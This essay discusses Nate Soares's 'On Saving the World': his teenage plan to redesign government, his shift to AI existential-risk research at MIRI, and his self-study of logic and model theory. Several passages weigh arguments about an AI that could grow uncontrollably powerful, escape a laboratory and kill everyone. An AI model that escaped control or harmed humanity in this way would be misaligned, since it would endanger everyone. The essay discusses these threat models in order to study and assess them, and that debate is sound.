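# Nate Soares's "On Saving the World" and his path into AI risk research

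## From age fourteen: a plan to redesign government

Nate Soares is an American researcher and writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from AI smarter than people. According to his Hachette Book Group author page, *Nate Soares*, he has worked in the field for more than a decade, after earlier jobs at Microsoft and Google. MIRI treats AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. In *On saving the world*, a January 2014 essay, Soares traces his path to that worry from a resolution he made at fourteen, when he thought government was the thing to fix.

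He wrote the essay for LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI risk that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and later copied it to his own blog, Minding Our Way. It is the fifth and last post in his "productivity sequence". He described what he had achieved in a recent burst of study in the first post, how he had done it in the next three, and why he had done it in this one. He promised readers a coming-of-age story and no techniques.

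"On Saving the World" describes these years in retrospect, after Soares had changed his mind. When a reader found the tone uncomfortably arrogant, Soares replied that he had tried to describe each stage from the viewpoint he held at the time, that he did not necessarily endorse those views, and that he had been far too arrogant in 2005. He also warned that the account makes the period seem more intense than it was. The project ran alongside an ordinary life, and he expected most of his friends to be surprised by it.

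### Nobody in charge

The earliest episode began on his eighth birthday, about a year after his first communion, when he asked his priest how to reaffirm his faith and do something for God. Soares hazily remembers giving away a chunk of his allowance and making a public confession at the next mass. The adults made a fuss of him, which puzzled him. He wondered why people who believed that the creator of the universe had told them what to do were content to sing hymns once a week and raise money for the church building while so many people elsewhere were sick and dying. He concluded that many people hold beliefs they are not willing to act on.

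Soares dates his acquaintance with "civilizational inadequacy" to that birthday. The term refers to the view that society leaves large, solvable problems unsolved because nobody competent is in charge of them. One birthday is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and may not be evidence for it at all. Soares admits it never occurred to him that the adults might not believe what they recited. A commenter suggested that he was supposed to pick up sociable habits at church and had taken the doctrine more literally than anyone intended. If so, the adults were acting on what they actually believed.

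The second episode influenced him more. At the end of ninth grade, Soares learned how the US government operates. He had been programming for about a year and a half and had come to like small designs in which the problem determines every step and nothing is arbitrary. He had also assumed, without examining the assumption, that very clever people had carefully tuned the government. Instead, it looked to him like a clunky heap of arbitrary rules with loopholes a child could abuse, and he could immediately think of a dozen improvements.

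Soares distrusted the dozen obvious fixes he had thought of, reasoning that a ninth-grader would not foresee their bad side effects. So he first proposed redesigning the system to test many changes in parallel, with machinery to adopt the ones that worked. He saw nothing like that in the real system, and nobody seemed to mind. His classmates memorised the rules for the test, and the adults argued over who should hold power within the system but never suggested altering it. From this he concluded that sickness, injustice and the rest were products of neglect, not necessary evils.

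That last step is too quick, because a problem may persist either because nobody is trying or because it is hard, and the result alone doesn't easily show which. Commenters on the essay pointed out that the framers of the US Constitution had looked for loopholes in earlier governments, especially England's. They required a census every ten years because England had "rotten boroughs", districts with a seat in Parliament and a tiny population. One commenter added that the separate states were, in theory, a way to test improvements in parallel, but did not know whether this had ever worked in practice. The same commenter granted that the framers failed to anticipate gerrymandering (drawing districts to favour one side), and that the Senate brings rotten boroughs back, since the largest state has 65 times the population of the smallest.

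Soares was perhaps half right. The gaps were real, but a rule that looks arbitrary to a programmer may exist to prevent an abuse he has never heard of. He can't distinguish such rules from unnecessary ones just by preferring designs without arbitrary parts.

### An ideal that corrects itself

At first Soares thought about how to push existing governments out of their stagnation. In 2005 a teacher he had been ranting to introduced him to *Ishmael*, Daniel Quinn's 1992 novel in which a gorilla teaches a man where civilisation went wrong. Soares disagreed with a few of its ideas then and with most of them by 2014, but the book led him to ask why he should improve the government when he could redesign it altogether, and what sort of world he was aiming for. He knew he could not put any answer into practice himself, but he thought governments would be easier to push with something to push them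 towards, and noted that the Communist Manifesto had once changed the world.

Soares knew the usual objections, that no one system suits everybody and that he was not wise enough to specify the right one. To get around them, he stopped trying to specify an ideal society directly and looked instead for a "meta-structure", an imperfect system that ratchets towards perfection and is optimal in the limit. The system also had to thrive with actual people in it, who are greedy and apathetic, and he thought communism and democracy both failed this condition.

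A system that keeps the reforms that work still needs a way to measure whether a reform works, and someone to apply that measure. People who disagree about what government is for will also disagree about the measure, and greedy people will try to rig it. Soares may well have had answers to these problems, but he has not given them publicly.

Soares also had no way to test his ideas. Once they went beyond what history had already tried, his only feedback was his own judgement. He repeatedly settled on an idea, thought it over for a few months, declared it perfect, and then found a fatal flaw. Eventually he noticed that he had usually been able to see the flaw in advance and had been explaining it away. He learned to stop at small doubts and investigate them early. He thinks this was the start of his training in how to reason. He was entirely self-taught, and it did not occur to him to read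 what others had written on the subject.

That was a real gain, but it should also lower a reader's confidence in the final design, because Soares had a long record of premature certainty and was still mostly checking his own work. He had settled on one design by the time he graduated from college, and in 2014 he was still fairly confident that it was good. He praised it in almost the same terms he used to describe his ninth-grade taste in software, saying that nature forces the design at every step and that it needs no arbitrary choices.

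### Listeners who stopped early

The plan also shaped his education. Soares chose not to pursue mathematics because he thought saving the world would take charisma, political connections and a solid understanding of how the major governments run. He went to college in Washington, D.C., to study political science, with a second major in computer science so that he could earn money if he had to. He found that political science was about politicians, but a required introductory course in economics showed him what he had been looking for, and he changed his major. His high school had offered no economics classes, and he had not known the field existed. He never acquired the charisma or the connections, and he says he failed completely at networking.

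Training in economics refined Soares's ideas, and he wanted someone to criticize them, but people got stuck three or four points before the part he found interesting. Many did not know basic economics or game theory. Others heard any suggestion as an attack from the opposing party, and aspiring politicians balked at the claim that democracy could not be the final form of government. LessWrong calls this obstacle inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps a listener must accept before a conclusion makes sense. Soares found that people who had already judged the conclusion would not go back over the steps with him, however slowly he went. He grew cautious about telling anyone, since a bad first hearing might do permanent damage.

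Ideas can be hard to follow without the right background, a problem known as inferential distance, but someone with an untested theory can too easily blame it when others disagree. Soares reports that nobody found flaws in his logic and that people simply failed to understand. If he counts every rejection as a failure to understand, he will never recognize a refutation, and keeping quiet further reduces the number of critics. His main protection was a handful of friends who knew enough economics to follow him and expose mistakes, and he says he came to value them highly for it.

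Since he could not persuade people by stating his ideas, he tried indirect routes. He attempted three technology start-ups. Two failed, and the third closed because its expected gains were lower than an industry salary. He then went to work in industry and ended up as a software engineer at Google. After work he began a book proposing simple, low-cost changes to the present system of government. He wanted readers to look past party quarrels and consider changing the framework, and he planned increasingly radical sequels. He also built a website, simplifience, to produce readers who could follow him. It combined rationality training, explanations of mathematics, and enthusiasm for science. He never felt comfortable publicising it, but his research for the site kept leading him to Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong.

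### The design nobody has seen

Soares left the design out of the essay, citing inferential distance, and said that he might write a series about it one day. One reader complained that this was teasing and asked for a short list of conclusions, which LessWrong's readers would surely not dismiss out of hand. Another thought that they surely would, and that this was why Yudkowsky had needed millions of words. A third summarized Yudkowsky's case about AI in eight short lines for fun, and a fourth reported getting better responses from summaries of a few paragraphs than from links to the originals. The least charitable commenter expected to agree with most of such a list, but had already decided that nothing in it would be true, important and novel at once.

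Soares revealed the most about his idea in a reply further down. He wrote that people once spent a long time thinking about better ways to run a government, then founded America, and that it turned out pretty well. He wanted to do that again, regularly and on small scales, preferably without tying each government to a territory. One reader asked whether he meant seasteading, the founding of new communities at sea. Another had thought the same, then realised this was exactly the sort of misunderstanding Soares had worried about.

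Soares had another chance to describe the design in June 2015, when he took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One questioner found the essay tantalising and frustrating, and asked for a bare summary of its main conclusions, which he would not have to defend. Soares answered more than thirty questions that afternoon but not this one. He does not appear to have published the design since, so readers have only his word that he found something important.

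### A million people trying

At fourteen, Soares distinguished between deciding to save the world, which he did, and believing that he would succeed, which he did not. He kept going because he reasoned that if everyone gives up on a practically impossible task, the one person in a million who could manage it never tries. He returns to the figure at the end of the essay, writing that if one person's chance is one in a million, then "there had better be a million people trying."

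A commenter did the sum. Suppose that a million people try and that each has an independent chance of one in a million. A single attempt fails with probability 0.999999, so the chance that all of them fail is that number multiplied by itself a million times, which comes very close to 1/e, or 36.8%. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63.2%

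Reaching a probability P of success takes ln(1 − P) / ln(0.999999) people. That is 4.6 million people for 99%, which the commenter thought too low when the world's survival was at stake, and 9.2 million for 99.99%. Returns diminish because each additional person matters only if everyone else fails. The millionth person adds a little over a third as much to the probability of success as the first.

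All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and the commenter added that they "can't possibly be." The group's chance of success depends on how the attempts are related. In the version Soares held at fourteen, exactly one person in a million is able to succeed and nobody knows who it is, so if all million try, success is certain. But if everyone faces the same obstacle, so that either all the attempts work or none do, a million people have the same one-in-a-million chance as one person. Each individual's odds are the same in both cases. Soares was at least not repeating an approach that many others shared, since he was working on ideas he could not find in the literature.

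The calculation also leaves out the harm that a failed attempt could do. If each attempt also has a one-in-a-million chance of doing great and lasting harm, a million independent attempts carry a 63% risk of at least one disaster, the same as the chance of a rescue. At one in a hundred thousand, disaster is practically certain. The chance of harm has to fall to about one in ten million per attempt before the total risk drops below 10%.

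One commenter who loved the line about a million people illustrated this worry with the history of communism. As a child, the commenter had read about communism and thought it ought to work. A young adult with the same temperament, living before anyone had tried it, would have put time and effort into it. But it failed, and the people who tried it were probably no less intelligent, so the commenter asked why anyone should expect to do better. It seemed safer to improve small things one at a time than to risk something awful in which many people die. The commenter conceded that this relies on society continuing to muddle through, which is in some doubt given the changes of recent centuries.

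One reader replied that communism also shows how powerful an idea can be. Soares had made the same point about the Manifesto, but that power also made the failure so harmful. Another reader argued that the slide into totalitarianism was partly foreseeable, and that the lesson is to take human nature into account, not to stop trying powerful ideas. Soares would presumably agree, since his design had to account for greed and apathy. But flaws are much easier to see in hindsight, and by his own account he had repeatedly declared an idea perfect while glossing over its fatal flaw.

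His ninth-grade idea is a better answer than either reply. If people test many changes side by side on a small scale, no single failure can do much damage, so it makes sense to want many attempts. An ideal for whole societies, worked out mostly in private, doesn't limit the damage in this way.

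## How LessWrong changed his priorities, to July 2013

While working on simplifience, Soares kept finding essays from the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series on how to think, which LessWrong's regulars expect newcomers to know. The essays made his points better than he did, but for a long time he read only some of them, mostly about ideas he had already had and was writing about. Eventually he realized that the essays he had skipped might extend what he had worked out alone. He still saw Yudkowsky as someone with similar insights about thinking, and did not consider that Yudkowsky might have a larger purpose, let alone one more pressing than Soares's own.

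A familiar pattern, "above all else", finally made Soares pay attention. He saw long, winding explanations, detours through subjects that looked irrelevant, and readers who dropped out to argue about something two or three steps before the interesting problem. He recognized from his own failures that another person was trying to close an inferential gap.

This was a good reason to keep reading but a poor reason to believe the author, since someone with a false theory would also write at length and see people drop out early. One commenter on Soares's essay, who had read a fair portion of the Sequences, called them a mixture of basic good sense and unfalsifiable theories extrapolated from pure mathematics. If that is right, a reader who agrees with the good sense may trust the author too readily on the rest. Another commenter suspected hindsight, since sensible ideas tend to look obvious once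 explained.

### The argument that persuaded him

Soares gives the argument in a few sentences, for readers who already knew it. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Society is bad at coordination problems, which people can solve only by acting together.
2. Little can hold back a strong intelligence.
3. An AI would not find good values by itself.
4. The whole future is at stake.

Soares concluded that AI was a more pressing problem than the design of governments. That conclusion also depends on people building an AI powerful enough to matter, a premise that the idea of an intelligence explosion is meant to support.

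The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which MIRI published in 2013, Yudkowsky treated this as a question about returns on reinvestment, asking how much more ability an AI gains when it uses its earlier gains to improve itself.

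A toy calculation shows why the answer matters. Suppose that an improvement of size 1 makes possible a further improvement of size k, which makes possible one of size k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

When k is 0.5, the total is 2 and the process dies out. When k is 0.9, the total is 10. When k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and growth continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of computer chips.

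The usual objection is that k will be small, because the easy improvements come first and experiments take time no matter how clever the experimenter is. Believers reply that a smarter AI is better at finding the hard improvements, and that the process doesn't have to run forever. The commenter who condensed Yudkowsky's case into eight lines allowed for a cap, but thought the AI would be incomprehensibly powerful by the time it reached it. Neither side had a measurement of k in 2013.

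The dispute continues. A commenter on *The Problem*, a later statement of MIRI's case, complained that the post leaves out important steps and implicitly assumes a very fast takeoff, meaning a very short transition from ordinary to overwhelmingly powerful AI. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) avoids this difficulty by assuming much weaker machines that are slightly better than people in the relevant fields and incapable of rapid self-improvement. A competent civilization would catch and contain them, but ours might not. Soares's conclusion could therefore hold without an intelligence explosion, but only by relying more on his low opinion of society.

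### Old beliefs and new ones

Soares had held that low opinion since boyhood. *My Most Costly Delusion* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a LessWrong post that links to Soares's essay, uses the example of a burning house to explain why such an opinion matters so much. If competent firefighters are three minutes away, running in to rescue someone is arrogant and probably adds one more person to rescue. If the nearest crew is three hours away, drunk and unfit, the case for running in is stronger.

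An obvious objection to the claim Soares formed in ninth grade is that society does react once a danger becomes real. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* still predicts that politicians and the public will then come down hard on AI companies, but reports that society is "still mostly not waking up". A commenter on *Beyond Fire Alarms: Freeing the Groupstruck*, an essay by Grace (2021) about how people come to take a danger seriously, saw very little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster, citing COVID-19, Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle. These examples support a more modest claim than Soares's, that society often reacts late. Lateness would be fatal only if AI gives little warning or the first disaster leaves no chance to recover.

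Soares had also long believed in the power of intelligence. As a schoolboy he decided that anyone smart enough should be able to find a way out of any mess. He then faked confidence until it became real, and found that his social limitations had been largely psychological. But his later life is evidence against the belief. He was clever and spent nine years on a plan, but he could not find powerful friends or get many people to take him seriously. Power also takes money, allies and time. The standard reply is that the gap between Soares and his classmates was tiny compared with the gap between people and a machine that thinks faster and can copy itself. That is plausible, but it makes this premise depend on the machine being very powerful.

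Soares had vaguely supposed that an AI would seek out good values. He gave up the idea easily because he was a moral relativist and didn't believe there was a single correct morality for it to discover. The argument doesn't really require relativism, since even if moral facts exist, a machine could know them and not care, much as a con man can understand honesty. LessWrong calls the underlying claim, that how effective an agent is doesn't determine what it wants, the orthogonality thesis. A commenter asked Soares whether he found the thesis intuitively true or had a proof, and got no answer.

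The thesis is also too weak for the argument. It is that a capable AI could have almost any goals, which leaves open the goals its makers will give it. The eight-line summary fills this gap with a much stronger claim, that human values are such a small target that even tiny errors would end in catastrophe. This claim is the weakest step in the argument, because people's values differ by more than a tiny amount, and most people would not call a future run by their neighbours a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's side can answer that neighbours share nearly all their brain wiring and keep one another in check, while a machine with no equals need not share that wiring or be kept in check by anyone.

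The scale of the stakes was new to Soares, who wrote that existential risk "had never even crossed my mind". He eventually wrote that humanity holds the entire future of the universe in its hands, and asked whether that was not justification enough. A commenter replied that it was too much. The commenter argued that if our descendants fill the universe, nearly everyone who ever lives will live after us, and we are among the very few who decide whether any of it happens. The commenter put the odds of being in such a position at one in 10^80, and thought it far more reasonable to conclude that something unknown prevents or suppresses expansion into space.

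Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that ordinary evidence overcomes such odds all the time. Any particular sequence of 266 coin flips has a probability of about one in 10^80, yet people believe the sequence they see. The objector answered that being at the dawn of a galactic civilization is like getting 266 heads in a row, which should make anyone suspect the coin. The objector's argument is stronger, but it barely weakens the case for working on AI. About seven billion people were alive in 2013, and a serious chance that all of them die is reason enough to act, whatever happens in other galaxies.

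### Why he did not keep working on government

Several commenters pressed Soares on whether better government might itself protect people from AI. He replied that he would have kept working on coordination if AI were millennia away, but he put AI on a "decades-to-centuries timescale" and thought replacing nations and governments would take about as long. He added that a friendly AI, meaning one that reliably serves human values, would also solve the coordination problems.

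His questioner thought the argument worked in both directions, because a society that coordinates well is more likely to build such an AI safely. When asked when an hour spent on AI became worth more than an hour spent on reorganizing society, Soares guessed 1850, since starting then would have allowed the theory to be ready as soon as computers were. The questioner doubted any date before about 1965, because very early work might only have hastened AI in general, and was not certain that AI was the better use of an hour even in 2014. Someone else pointed out that even modern set theory did not exist in 1850.

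The guess suggests that Soares would have preferred AI even a century before anyone could build a computer, so his choice did not depend on AI being close. He has since come to think that AI is close. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that he thinks humanity more likely than not does not have another ten years. If he is right, slow government reform would come too late, and slow research might too.

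He also had a more personal reason, having decided that he had no great advantage in reform. He lacked political influence, and most of the mental skills he had built up would transfer to AI. This reason would not apply to everyone who accepts the argument. One commenter had found MIRI more than ten years earlier and contributed to its work, then turned to designing political systems. The commenter still thought MIRI's work was extremely important, but admitted to some laziness and also did not want everything to depend on one approach.

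### The question he had never asked

When Soares learned about the risk from AI, he also realized that in nearly ten years he had "not once" considered whether designing better social systems was the best way to improve the world. This realization disturbed him more than what he had learned about AI. Not asking this question would have been a mistake even if AI had turned out to be harmless, because he had promised himself at fourteen to save the world, and government was only the means he could see at that age.

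Elsewhere in the essay, Soares mentions "constant doubt" about whether he was on the best path or merely the easiest, which is hard to reconcile with never having considered the question. Perhaps he doubted his effort and methods but not his goal. He had trained himself to look for flaws in each design, and a person can do that for years without questioning the decision to design governments in the first place.

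He resolved to "halt, melt, and catch fire", LessWrong slang for stopping completely when a basic assumption fails. Switching from government to AI would have repeated his error of seizing on a big problem because he happened to come across it. He had overlooked every existential risk, which would include engineered plagues and nuclear war as well as AI, and he might have overlooked other things. So he tried to start from scratch and named some traps to avoid.

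One was Yudkowsky himself. Soares had learned about the subject from a single gifted advocate, so he had heard only one side of the argument. Reading objections would help correct for this, but Soares does not say whose objections he read.

Another was the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than a bare one. "An AI escapes from a laboratory in 2040, builds a virus and kills everyone" sounds more convincing than "everyone dies in 2040", but it can't be more likely, since it is only one of the ways everyone might die. Long arguments have a similar weakness. If his four premises and the arrival of strong AI are independent and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A one-in-three chance of extinction would still outrank most problems. Soares's essay is itself a nice narrative, and one reader joked about having to accept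 his ideas because rejecting them would mean rejecting his status as the protagonist.

He also worried about arguments that rest on enormous stakes, known on LessWrong as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 10^30 people by magic if he doesn't get it. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in 10^20, the expected number of deaths is ten billion. By that simple calculation, you should pay him, and anyone else who names a big enough number. The case for AI risk avoids this problem if the danger is reasonably likely. Soares's line about a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world comes closer to it. But a million people's small chances can add up to a large one, as votes do, while the mugger's threat stays absurd however many people pay.

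The last trap he names is trusting inside views too much. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they add up the steps and expect to finish in six weeks. The outside view is that their neighbours' kitchens all took three months. Applied to AI, the outside view is that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong, though nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Applied to Soares, it is that he had repeatedly declared an idea perfect and then found a fatal flaw, so a new certainty deserved suspicion too.

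### Agreement by July 2013

The re-examination took "many months", and by July 2013 Soares had come to agree with MIRI's conclusions. He says he read a lot and weighed the evidence, but he does not list the evidence, name the other risks he considered and rejected, or say which conclusions he means. Someone could believe that AI threatens everyone without believing that it is the most urgent problem, or that MIRI's mathematical research is the way to solve it.

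Soares ended up agreeing with Yudkowsky, the author he was trying not to favour. This could have happened because Yudkowsky was right or because Soares's precautions failed. There is some evidence that the precautions worked, since Soares told a commenter that he had really wanted the answer to be government reform and found it hard to give up. But joining MIRI also appealed to him. It had already found people who would work on the problem instead of arguing about whether it existed, and he compared joining them to skipping ahead ten years. After nearly a decade of talking to people who stopped listening, he must have found it hard to weigh that prospect neutrally.

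Later readers have treated the essay as a model. Nikola and Wang (2021), in *Helping newcomers be more objective with career choice*, suggested it for people who discover effective altruism but cling to their earlier career plans, though they doubted that it suited beginners. A commenter on their post described the problem as people deciding in middle school how to improve the world and never updating that view. That describes Soares before the Sequences well. But if effective altruism gives newcomers stories of people converting to its causes, they will seldom read about anyone who re-examined an old plan just as carefully and kept it.

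Jeff Kaufman's change of mind is easier to inspect because he published his reasons before and after it. Kaufman (2015) argued in *Why Global Poverty?* that effective altruists should prioritize global poverty, and a critic responded in *On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts*. In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*, Kaufman pointed to concrete projects in biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks. He now thought that people leaving a well-paid job to do something directly useful would probably achieve more by working on existential risk, if the work suited them. He did not extend this to donations, because the good projects were short of people, not money.

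## Teaching himself MIRI's mathematics, August to December 2013

In August 2013, weeks after coming to agree with MIRI, Soares began working through the MIRI course list, a set of subjects and textbooks recommended to people who might one day do MIRI's research. Louie Helm of MIRI had compiled it with some interns and posted it on LessWrong as *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*. Helm had once assumed that building a friendly AI was mostly a programming problem, but had since decided that it was mostly a mathematical one, because nobody had yet turned ideas such as self-reference and good decision-making into exact theories.

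The list covers 22 subjects, including cognitive science, functional programming, quantum computing, probability and machine learning. One commenter objected that it left out game theory and the theory of voting, which matter to an AI that has to deal with other agents or combine many people's preferences. In the comments on the *MIRI research guide*, which replaced the list in 2014, Soares explained that before MIRI turned to its technical questions, Helm had probably included anything that seemed useful or somewhat relevant.

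Helm recommended set theory as practice in choosing axioms to capture an intuition, finding their flaws and fixing them. He included logic because he expected advanced AI to rewrite itself, which would require reasoning about its own reasoning. Kurt Gödel had proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove or disprove every arithmetical statement and can't prove its own consistency. Helm thought a self-improving AI would need some way around these results.

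Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's, shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI reasons in a formal system T and wants to build a successor that also reasons in T. To trust whatever the successor proves, the AI would like to show, for every statement S, that if T proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when it can already prove S. A consistent T can't prove "0 = 1", for example, so it can't prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. The AI therefore can't approve an equally powerful successor on the grounds that everything the successor proves is true. It could avoid the obstacle by settling for strong evidence, as people do with their colleagues, but MIRI wanted to understand safe self-modification in principle before anyone built a practical system.

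Soares began with degrees in computer science and economics. He had taken only two mathematics courses outside computer science, but he knew some Haskell, a programming language closely tied to logic, and some type theory, which classifies expressions to rule out meaningless combinations. He called his mathematical background moderately strong. A reader without that background would probably progress more slowly.

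### Seven books in eighteen weeks

He began with two psychology books, *Heuristics and Biases* and *Cognitive Science*, which have little bearing on MIRI's mathematical research. He then turned to *Basic Category Theory for Computer Scientists*, Paul Halmos's *Naïve Set Theory*, *Model Theory* by C. C. Chang and H. Jerome Keisler, *Computability and Logic*, and *The Logic of Provability*. He stopped partway through *Model Theory* and read only part of *The Logic of Provability*.

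In the first post of his productivity sequence, Soares dated this work from 11 August to 12 December, just under 18 weeks, and estimated the total at a little under 500 hours. He reported 30 to 40 hours a week, except in November, when he managed 5 to 15. That gives a range of

13.3 weeks × 30 hours + 4.3 weeks × 5 hours ≈ 420 hours

to

13.3 weeks × 40 hours + 4.3 weeks × 15 hours ≈ 600 hours.

His estimate is consistent with his other figures, though all of them are his own recollection. He was also working at Google while he studied, and he admitted that his performance there slipped from "exemplary" to "good". He also became increasingly stressed. Soares could usually forget about work once he left the office, but a packed timetable wore him down even when he had time for everything on it.

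He reviewed the books for LessWrong as he went. In *Book Review: Naïve Set Theory*, he wrote that Halmos's hundred pages were short enough to finish in a week and that none of the ideas were very surprising. Halmos builds the numbers out of sets, starting with the empty set as 0 and defining each later number as the set of all smaller ones, so 7 is a member of 8. Soares got the most from the difference between ordinal numbers, which describe an order, and cardinal numbers, which describe a quantity. If one more person joins the back of an infinite queue, the ordinal changes because somebody now stands behind infinitely many others. The cardinal stays the same because the newcomer could be given the first number and everyone else's number could go up by one.

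Soares complained that Halmos presents axioms as facts. He saw them as tools, and thought the useful question was whether an axiom applied to what he was working on. He also doubted that AI research needed much set theory, and guessed that logic, model theory and the theory of provability mattered more.

*Computability and Logic* wasn't on the list, but Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had suggested it as a way into provability logic, the study of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. In *Book Review: Computability and Logic*, Soares called it a poor introduction to that subject but an excellent one to nearly everything leading up to it. He especially liked that it works through constructions other textbooks only mention.

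One of these shows that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose all possible programs are numbered, and a program H can tell whether program n stops when given the number n. Someone could then write a program D that, given n, runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". D has a number too. Given that number, D stops exactly when it doesn't stop, so H can't exist. The book then describes the workings of a computer in sentences of logic. A general test of whether one sentence follows from others would therefore also decide which programs stop, so no such test exists.

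The book reaches Löb's theorem by its eighteenth chapter. Soares thought the theorem quite relevant to MIRI's recent work, and he recommended adding the book to the list. He already knew the material on computability well, though, so he spent some of his 500 hours reviewing it.

### Three passes through *Model Theory*

Soares struggled most with *Model Theory*. He had found set theory and category theory easy, so he skipped introductory logic. About ten weeks into his studies, he wrote in *On learning difficult things* that for the first time in his life he had read a chapter of a textbook and understood nothing. Each chapter took him about three passes. On the first, he looked up words and symbols and checked the proofs line by line, which convinced him that the results were true, but he didn't know what they were about. On the second, he learned what the theorems meant. On the third, he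 saw why anyone would want to prove those theorems rather than others.

Soares gives no worked example, but a small theorem illustrates what each pass can add. In model theory, a theory is a set of sentences in a formal language, and a model of it is a structure in which all those sentences are true. The theorem is that a theory with arbitrarily large finite models also has an infinite model.

The proof uses the compactness theorem, which says that a set of sentences has a model if every finite selection from it has one. For each number n, the proof adds to the theory the sentence "there are at least n things". A finite selection contains only finitely many of these new sentences. If the largest n among them is 50, some finite model of the original theory has at least 50 things and satisfies the whole selection. By compactness, the enlarged theory has a model, which must be infinite because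 it contains at least n things for every n.

On a first reading, a reader can check each step and accept the conclusion. On a second, the reader sees what the theorem rules out. No set of axioms in this language is true of every finite group (a group is a basic structure in algebra) and of no infinite one, because finite groups come in every size. On a further reading, the reader sees that the theorem's purpose is to show a limit on what the language can express. Much the same trick produces strange versions of arithmetic, with numbers larger than every ordinary whole number. A later chapter on strange arithmetics then looks like a natural next step, which is how Soares knew he was making progress.

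Soares took on the *Model Theory* textbook without the preparation that *Computability and Logic* would have given him, and he got through it by rereading. He thought this hard route had taught him logic and model theory together efficiently, but he wouldn't wish it on others. The logic he studied afterwards was easy. He later called the *Model Theory* textbook "rather brutal" and said that MIRI's research required only its first two chapters or so.

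The difficulty also reduced the time he spent studying. While reading *Model Theory*, he studied for only 30 to 50% of the time he set aside, compared with a usual rate that he guessed was about 80%. In a week with 35 hours set aside, that is 10 to 18 hours of study instead of his usual 28. When he met a hard idea, he often turned to fiction or email before coming back to it. At other times he felt wide awake and kept reading, but could no longer follow simple proofs. If his estimate of 500 hours counts time set aside, he studied for rather less than that.

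Soares's main advice was to study with a partner. He had lost whole days to trivial errors, such as misreading a symbol, that a partner could have corrected in ten seconds. The partner need not know more than the student, as long as they make different mistakes. Soares had not managed to find a partner himself, so he had not tested this advice.

When Soares couldn't do a chapter's exercises, he wrote an explanation of the chapter in a text file, sketching the proofs in his own words and saying why each idea mattered. This showed him what he only thought he had learned, and often made the exercises easy. Writing in a text file gave him no feedback, but when he explained the subject to LessWrong readers in *Mental context for model theory*, a commenter warned against confusing a model with a list of which sentences are true. The fractions and the real numbers, for example, are different structures,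 but the same sentences about addition are true in both. Soares conceded that he had far underestimated how much he needed to teach before he could express even the easy parts.

He also recommended leaving slack in the timetable, because deliberately doing less than one can may produce more in the long run. He said he was not following that advice either.

Research on study methods supports some of this. Dunlosky and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Students' Learning With Effective Learning Techniques*, reviewed ten common methods and rated practice testing as highly useful, self-explanation as moderately useful and rereading as poor. Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan (2017), in *Rethinking the Use of Tests*, combined the results of many experiments and found that practice tests beat restudying by about half a standard deviation. Bisra and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Self-Explanation*,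 found a benefit of similar size when teachers or software prompted learners to explain the material to themselves.

Soares's habits fit these findings better than his praise of rereading suggests, because he considered exercises one of the best ways to learn and used explanation to reach the point where he could do them. Experiments on rereading mostly involve texts that students can follow the first time, so they don't show that someone who has understood nothing should avoid a second reading. But once a chapter makes sense, the evidence favours doing problems over reading it again.

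### Habit, distraction and harder targets

Soares kept studying for four months while working full-time. In *Habitual Productivity*, he credits a routine he had followed for years, spending two days a week with other people and five on something constructive. The routine came from a dislike of wasted time that he had felt since he was nine or ten. He felt guilty at parties, hurried through hikes to get back to work, and took books to concerts. He advises readers to find a healthier way to the same habit, perhaps by doing a little useful work very regularly.

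He had already found that guilt was a bad way to fight akrasia, the failure to do what one has decided is best. Relying on guilt had led him into spells of low output and depression. *Deregulating Distraction, Moving Towards the Goal, and Level Hopping* describes what he did instead. As a child he rarely spent his allowance, because when he wanted a toy his parents told him he could buy it and left him to think about what else the money might buy. He began treating his time the same way. He allowed himself any distraction, but accepted that once he was hooked he would let it run its course. That made him careful about starting, so he chose films over television shows and single novels over long series.

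Soares used "moving towards the goal" to mean working without constantly deciding to work. Once he had truly adopted a goal, he trusted habit to keep him going and spent his mental effort looking for the easiest route. This probably describes his experience accurately, but it is hard to copy. He took a few months to adopt the goal that fully, and he says little about how a reader who lacks the habit could develop it.

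He also distrusted his own sense of his limits. He noticed that most people who succeeded at National Novel Writing Month, in which participants try to write 50,000 words each November, only just passed the target and felt stretched to the limit. He inferred that many would have reached 60,000 if that had been the target. The inference is shaky, because people often stop once they reach a target, and a higher one might have made more of them give up. Still, he began "level hopping", raising the difficulty whenever he suspected he had become complacent. One idea was to keep studying while writing 75,000 words for the event, which may explain his low study hours that November. He counts another of these jumps, skipping introductory logic, as a failure.

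### The false deadline

Soares saved his most controversial techniques for *Dark Arts of Rationality*, where he recommends cultivating some false beliefs. His premise is that people don't directly control their motivation. A musician who wants fame may practise harder and write better songs if she comes to love music for its own sake. So it can help to turn a means into an end, though Soares had mostly not done this himself.

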